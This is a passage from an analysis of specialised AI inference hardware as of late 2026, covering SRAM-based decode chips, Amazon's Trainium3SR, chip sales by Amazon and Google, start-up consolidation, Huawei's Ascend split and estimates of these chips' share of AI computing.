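Suppliers of SRAM-based chips respond that the speed gap is physical, because the chip that reads a model's weights fastest will generate text fastest. Talpade puts Cerebras's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a GB300 GPU, which matches the CS-4 but is about twice the ratio for the CS-3. Cerebras says this makes decoding about ten times as fast, since other delays offset most of the difference. In May, the company said that only wafer-scale hardware could match its speed of nearly 1,000 tokens a second on a trillion-weight model, VentureBeat reported.

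That claim looks weaker now that OpenAI's Jalapeño, which has HBM, has reached about 70% of that speed on a similar model. On GPT-OSS 120B, which has a ninth as many weights, Jalapeño reached 1,459 tokens a second, and Cerebras claims three times that for the CS-4. Cerebras (2026) offers thousands of tokens a second on open models but only up to 750 on GPT-5.6 Sol. SRAM's advantage seems largest for models small enough to fit on a few wafers.

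Suppliers differ on how widely customers need speed. Andy Hock, the strategy chief of Cerebras, says that agents make it a hard requirement (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic workflows make speed a requirement, says Cerebras*). AMD, which sells GPUs and is working with Cerebras, is more cautious. It separates coding and live assistants, which need fast answers, from high-volume work, where the aim is to produce as many tokens as possible. Nakamura gives an example that fits neither group neatly, in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to find a fault in a graphics driver. He reached a one-line fix after 24 test patches and 18 restarts of the computer, which faster tokens would not have shortened.

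The best support for the SRAM makers' case comes from Amazon, a competitor. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon unveiled Trainium3SR, an SRAM-based decode chip, days after Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost. Amazon already has one of the cheapest general accelerators and is adding a second chip for customers who want faster answers than Trainium3 can give.

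## December 2026: who designs, buys and rents the hardware

### Trainium3SR

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced Trainium3SR on 1 December. It uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new SRAM-based Amazon chip for decode, the same split that Cerebras and Nvidia make when they pair wafers with GPU racks.

AWS demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open model that Amazon released the same day. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. The higher figure is a peak for what Amazon calls Turbo mode, according to *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (EconoTimes, 2026). AWS offers Trainium3SR only as a limited preview and promises more capacity over the next few months.

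Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active, Xie and colleagues report. At half a byte per weight, 2,200 tokens a second require this much memory bandwidth:

55 billion × 0.5 bytes × 2,200 ≈ 60 TB/s

Three of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could read that much in theory. In practice, GPU delays leave little of the 0.45 milliseconds available for each token. SRAM shortens those delays, but Amazon would need 550 GB of it to hold all of Ergo's weights, which would take 13 Cerebras wafers.

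Amazon's peak is more than twice the 981 tokens a second that Cerebras reached on Kimi K2.6, but Amazon measured its own model on its own hardware. The gain for users depends on how fast the general chip already is. An agent would take about two minutes to write 50,000 tokens in sequence at 400 tokens a second, and 23 seconds at 2,200. If it also spends ten minutes running tools, the whole task drops from about 12 minutes to a little over 10.

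### Amazon and Google sell chips to other companies

So far, companies have been able to use Trainium only by renting it from AWS. On 29 October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon would start selling chips outside its own cloud in late 2027, and predicted "a very significant business". According to *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026), Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Xie and colleagues write that the plan covers Trainium3.

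The plan matters most to firms that cannot afford to design a chip. A $500 million design would add $500,000 to the cost of each chip if a firm used only 1,000. Amazon has one million Trainium2 chips serving Claude, according to a DEV Community write-up of an AWS talk, and the same design would add $500 to the cost of each. Xie and colleagues also think Amazon can undercut its competitors because their markups are so large. To make switching easier, Amazon has released TorchNeuron, software that runs programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI framework, on Trainium. Ehsan thinks TorchNeuron threatens Nvidia more than the chip does, since many buyers stay with GPUs because their programs depend on Nvidia's software.

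The chip may be dated by the time outside buyers get it. AWS expects its first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027, with five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). It already rents servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which it says deliver two and a half times the inference performance of its GB300 servers.

Amazon also has reasons to keep its chips. Jassy said that selling a chip brings in money at once, but renting it out through AWS can earn more over five or six years. Cash is attractive now because Amazon's investments exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months. But AWS cannot rent out the chips that Amazon sells, and it has $578 billion of signed orders to fulfil. Jassy said that Amazon would probably review the balance every year, so a company planning to buy Trainium for several years could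 not be sure of its supply.

Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from these deals in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. The current generation comes in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Selling TPU 8i would spread specialised inference hardware in the strict sense, but selling Amazon's Trainium3 would not, because it is a general accelerator.

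Google rents out TPUs in its cloud, sells TPU systems for customers' own buildings, and supplies TPUs to its joint cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. A Morgan Stanley analyst estimated in August that TPU sales outside Google's cloud could reach $84 billion in 2027. Google's managers called system sales "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud business's growth in the third quarter, when its revenue reached $30.7 billion, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. One buyer of these systems is Anthropic, which is not a typical company because it develops AI.

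### Company by company

The table lists the main companies that design, buy or rent specialised inference hardware. It includes Anthropic's use of Trainium, a general chip, because Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of inference capacity. The scale column separates capacity in use from capacity that companies have only promised to buy or build.

| Company | Designs | Buys or rents | Scale | Status |
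|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU 8i | – | Most revenue from outside sales due in 2027 | TPU deliveries to customers under way |
| Amazon | Trainium3SR | Cerebras systems, on a lease | More Trainium3SR capacity due within months | Trainium3SR in preview, lease announced |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Rents Cerebras wafers | Jalapeño: 100 MW planned next; Cerebras: 750 MW committed | Jalapeño due by the end of 2026, wafers in service |
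| Anthropic | Team in formation | Rents Trainium | 1 million Trainium2 chips in use; up to 5 GW of Trainium reportedly committed | Own chip at an early stage, Trainium in service |
| Microsoft | Maia | Agreement with Cerebras | First Cerebras revenue expected in early 2027 | Cerebras deal announced |
| Oracle | – | Agreement with Cerebras | Not public | Announced |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPX, under licence | – | 256 chips per rack | In full production |
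| Nebius | – | Buys LPX to rent out | First customer to commit | Announced |
| Groq | Its own chips | Buys LPX racks | 13 data centres | Own chips in service, LPX announced |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | – | Third quarter: $142 million from cloud and services, $69 million from hardware | In service |
| G42 | – | Buys from Cerebras | About $120 million in 2025 | Delivered |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University | – | Buys from Cerebras | About $320 million in 2025 | Delivered |
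| AMD | Hardwired chips, through Taalas | – | $2.9 billion purchase | No product date |
| Block, Figma, GSK and others | – | Rent from Cerebras | Not public | In service |

Apart from the two customers in the United Arab Emirates, almost every buyer in the table is a cloud company or an AI developer that sells tokens or computing time to others. Cerebras's two largest customers of 2025 spent about $440 million between them, more than six times what all its hardware customers spent in the third quarter of 2026. No broad group of buyers has emerged to make up for the fall in hardware sales.

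Companies that design their own chips also buy GPUs. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. Jassy said that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that pace it would install about 4.5 million in two years, so Nvidia would supply about 44% of them and most of the rest would presumably be Trainium. Very few would be SRAM-based chips at first, since Trainium3SR is only in preview.

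### What ordinary companies buy and rent

Evidence that ordinary companies buy inference hardware for their own buildings is thin, and most of it comes from sellers. Manuel Botija, head of product at the Dutch chip start-up Axelera, argued in November that cost and power had kept companies from owning AI hardware. *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that a rack of GPUs costs at least $1 million and usually needs liquid cooling. Axelera's server draws 6 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. An ordinary company's rack can typically supply 20 to 30 kilowatts, so the server can share a rack with existing storage and network equipment.

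Botija's comparison overstates the barrier, because Deloitte estimates that a company can buy a single server with eight GPUs for half that price or less. Botija also said that the 6-kilowatt server could perform like a data-centre GPU. A GB300 GPU draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the server would have to match more than four of them to save electricity. Axelera has been shipping an earlier chip since September, but the server uses its new Titania design, and Botija named no company that had bought one.

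SambaNova's latest system lets buyers keep more of their existing equipment. It combines the company's chips with Intel's server processors. The two companies announced it in April 2026 and aimed to release it in the second half of the year (ABI Research, 2026). SambaNova's chip uses both SRAM and HBM, and can run all of inference or only decode. It can work beside any maker's GPUs, so a company that already owns GPUs could add fast decode without replacing them. ABI Research thought the announcement credible but found no worked example of how another company's accelerator would fit into the system. Until a buyer reports one, the cost of making the parts work together is hard to judge.

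Renting has grown much faster. AWS sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that, according to Jassy, Bedrock's token volume had risen nearly 17-fold in a year and spending by Fortune 500 companies had risen nearly sevenfold. Inference now brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, although Jassy thinks companies are still very early in using it at scale.

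These figures cover the use of AI models on every kind of chip in AWS's data centres, but they show how companies can come to use new hardware without choosing it. In *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), AWS called Trainium3 its fastest accelerator on Bedrock, with more than five times the output per megawatt of Trainium2. A company that pays for tokens on Bedrock need not know which chip produces them, and AWS can move its requests to a cheaper or faster chip without the company changing any software. If Trainium3SR works as promised, it could reach Bedrock's customers in the same way.

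### What became of the start-ups

The best-known start-ups now depend on the large chip companies they set out to beat. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its engineers. AMD bought Taalas. Cerebras went public and now has partnerships with AMD, Amazon and Nvidia. Goldman wrote in January that Intel had reportedly signed preliminary terms to buy SambaNova, but by April the two were presenting a joint product as partners.

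d-Matrix, which has Microsoft's backing, raised $275 million late in 2025 at a valuation of $2 billion. Its chip gives up some of a GPU's flexibility for speed and efficiency, much as Groq's does. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research, expected d-Matrix's next funding round to value it far more highly after Nvidia's deal with Groq. Freund also noted that people increasingly saw Cerebras as a target for a takeover before it floated.

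Investors also put $475 million into Unconventional AI, the company of Naveen Rao, who previously ran AI at the software company Databricks. Rao argues that Groq, d-Matrix and Cerebras are only improving the same kind of digital computer that engineers have built for 80 years. His company wants to use the physical behaviour of silicon to calculate, and to redesign neural networks to suit it. Rao expects this to take five years or more, so it will not affect what companies can buy in the near future.

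The partnerships make it less likely that a buyer's supplier will fail and stop maintaining its software, because Nvidia or AMD sells the product instead of a small chip company. But they leave buyers with fewer independent suppliers to negotiate with. Nvidia sells both the GPU and the Groq chip beside it, so it can set the price of the pair.

### China's inference chips

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, has split one generation of its Ascend processor into two versions. It announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950PR would handle prefill and recommendation systems, starting in early 2026, and that the 950DT would handle decode and training, starting at the end of the year. The prefill version has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the decode version has 144 GB at 4 TB/s.

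For a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, the bandwidth formula gives a limit of 23 tokens a second per user on the prefill chip and 57 on the decode chip. The decode chip's limit is slightly higher than that of an Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022, and half that of a B200. Huawei split the work between two chips to save money on memory for prefill rather than to reach the speeds of SRAM-based chips. If demand for inference falls, the decode chip's owner can use it to train models instead.

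Chinese companies can also sell fast output without new chips. Xiaomi and Z.ai already run fast versions of their models on Nvidia GPUs with better software. Huawei's schedule shows what chips it intended to make, but not how many Chinese companies have installed them.

### How much of all AI computing this hardware represents

Spending gives the simplest estimate. Cerebras is the only maker of SRAM-based chips that publishes quarterly results, and its adjusted revenue was $231 million in the third quarter of 2026. Ehsan puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89.02 billion in a single recent quarter:

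$231 million ÷ $89.02 billion ≈ 0.26%

Comparing revenue understates Cerebras's share, because most of its revenue is rent. A machine that Cerebras installs this year will earn money for several years, while Nvidia's customers pay for a GPU once. Power is a fairer measure, though it takes more steps to calculate.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is worth about $27 million per megawatt, and OpenAI uses each stage of capacity for three or four years, so one megawatt in service brings in about $1.7 million to $2.2 million a quarter. If other customers pay similar prices, Cerebras's $142 million of quarterly cloud and service revenue represents 64 to 85 megawatts. OpenAI accounted for about $72 million of that, or 32 to 43 megawatts, which is around 5% of the 750 megawatts it has agreed to buy. The true figures are probably slightly higher, because Cerebras subtracts the value of OpenAI's warrants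 from this revenue. Machines that Cerebras sells outright add just over 2 megawatts, since $69 million buys about 90 systems.

Groq aims to have 200 megawatts by 2027, so it presumably has less than that today. Cerebras has 85, so the two companies together have at most about 285 megawatts in service.

For comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117% in a year. If it rose evenly, it came to about $284 billion over the last four quarters. At $50,000 and 1.4 kilowatts per GPU:

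$284 billion ÷ $50,000 ≈ 5.7 million GPUs

5.7 million × 1.4 kW ≈ 8 GW

285 MW ÷ (8,000 MW + 285 MW) ≈ 3.4%

Cerebras's part is about 1%. The real share of all AI computing is probably lower than 3.4%, because the 8 gigawatts leave out older GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and the power that servers use beyond their GPUs. Two other factors would raise the share. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment, and the estimate leaves out LPX racks, which Nvidia has been making in volume only since August.

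The share grows if inference chips with HBM count too. If half of the $84 billion in TPU sales that Morgan Stanley's analyst expects for 2027 is for TPU 8i, and Nvidia keeps selling at its current pace of $356 billion a year, TPU 8i would make up about a tenth of the two companies' combined sales. That is a guess about next year, whereas the 3.4% is for machines already in service.

Companies have committed to far more specialised inference hardware than they have installed, and almost all of the commitments are OpenAI's. It has agreed to take 750 megawatts from Cerebras, reportedly 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom by the end of 2029. If Nvidia kept selling GPUs at the pace of its $89 billion quarter, it would add about 10 gigawatts a year, or 40 gigawatts from 2026 to 2029. OpenAI's 13.75 gigawatts would then be about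 a quarter of the total, and OpenAI would account for the whole increase in specialised capacity. That share is an upper limit, because it assumes that OpenAI takes everything it has agreed to, that all of Nvidia's 3 gigawatts are Groq chips, and that GPU sales stop growing.

### What limits wider use

Supply is the tightest limit for now. Jassy said that the designers of advanced chips share one manufacturer, TSMC, and that "everybody gets an allocation". *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that customers have already booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. Google told investors in July that it would rent capacity from other companies until it had built enough itself. A company that cannot get TPUs or Trainium in the cloud may look to a smaller supplier, but smaller suppliers have even less influence over TSMC. Groq's chips don't need a TSMC allocation because Samsung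 makes them.

Power and buildings take longer to add than chips. Millward reports that AWS has planned its investments eight to ten quarters ahead and is discussing deals for hundreds of megawatts or more that run into 2029. Few companies outside the AI industry can say how much computing they will need in 2029. Small air-cooled servers avoid the problem, but they lose much of the speed that makes specialised hardware attractive.

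Separated inference also depends on scheduling software, which ABI Research considers as important to Nvidia's position as its chips. Nvidia supplies its own, Dynamo, while AMD relies on open-source programs that spread inference over groups of GPUs. The open-source programs give cloud companies more freedom to adapt the system but leave them more of the work. ABI Research expects companies to keep using only GPUs for all but the most expensive tokens. It notes that this suits Nvidia, which would otherwise lose GPU sales to its own faster product.

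Customers who want fast output also have few models to choose from. Amazon has so far shown Trainium3SR's speed on only one model, and OpenAI's Ultrafast service covers only OpenAI's models. Jassy predicts that within two to three years, six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of tasks, and that many customers will use several in one application. According to 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the same call, Jassy sees this as the reason to offer them all through Bedrock.

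Using several models is easy for a customer who rents, but very expensive for one who owns SRAM-based machines. Six models the size of Ergo need 3.3 TB at half a byte per weight, which would fill 75 Cerebras wafers costing about $56 million at the price estimated earlier. One Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, so it could hold all six with room for users' caches, although each user would get slower answers.
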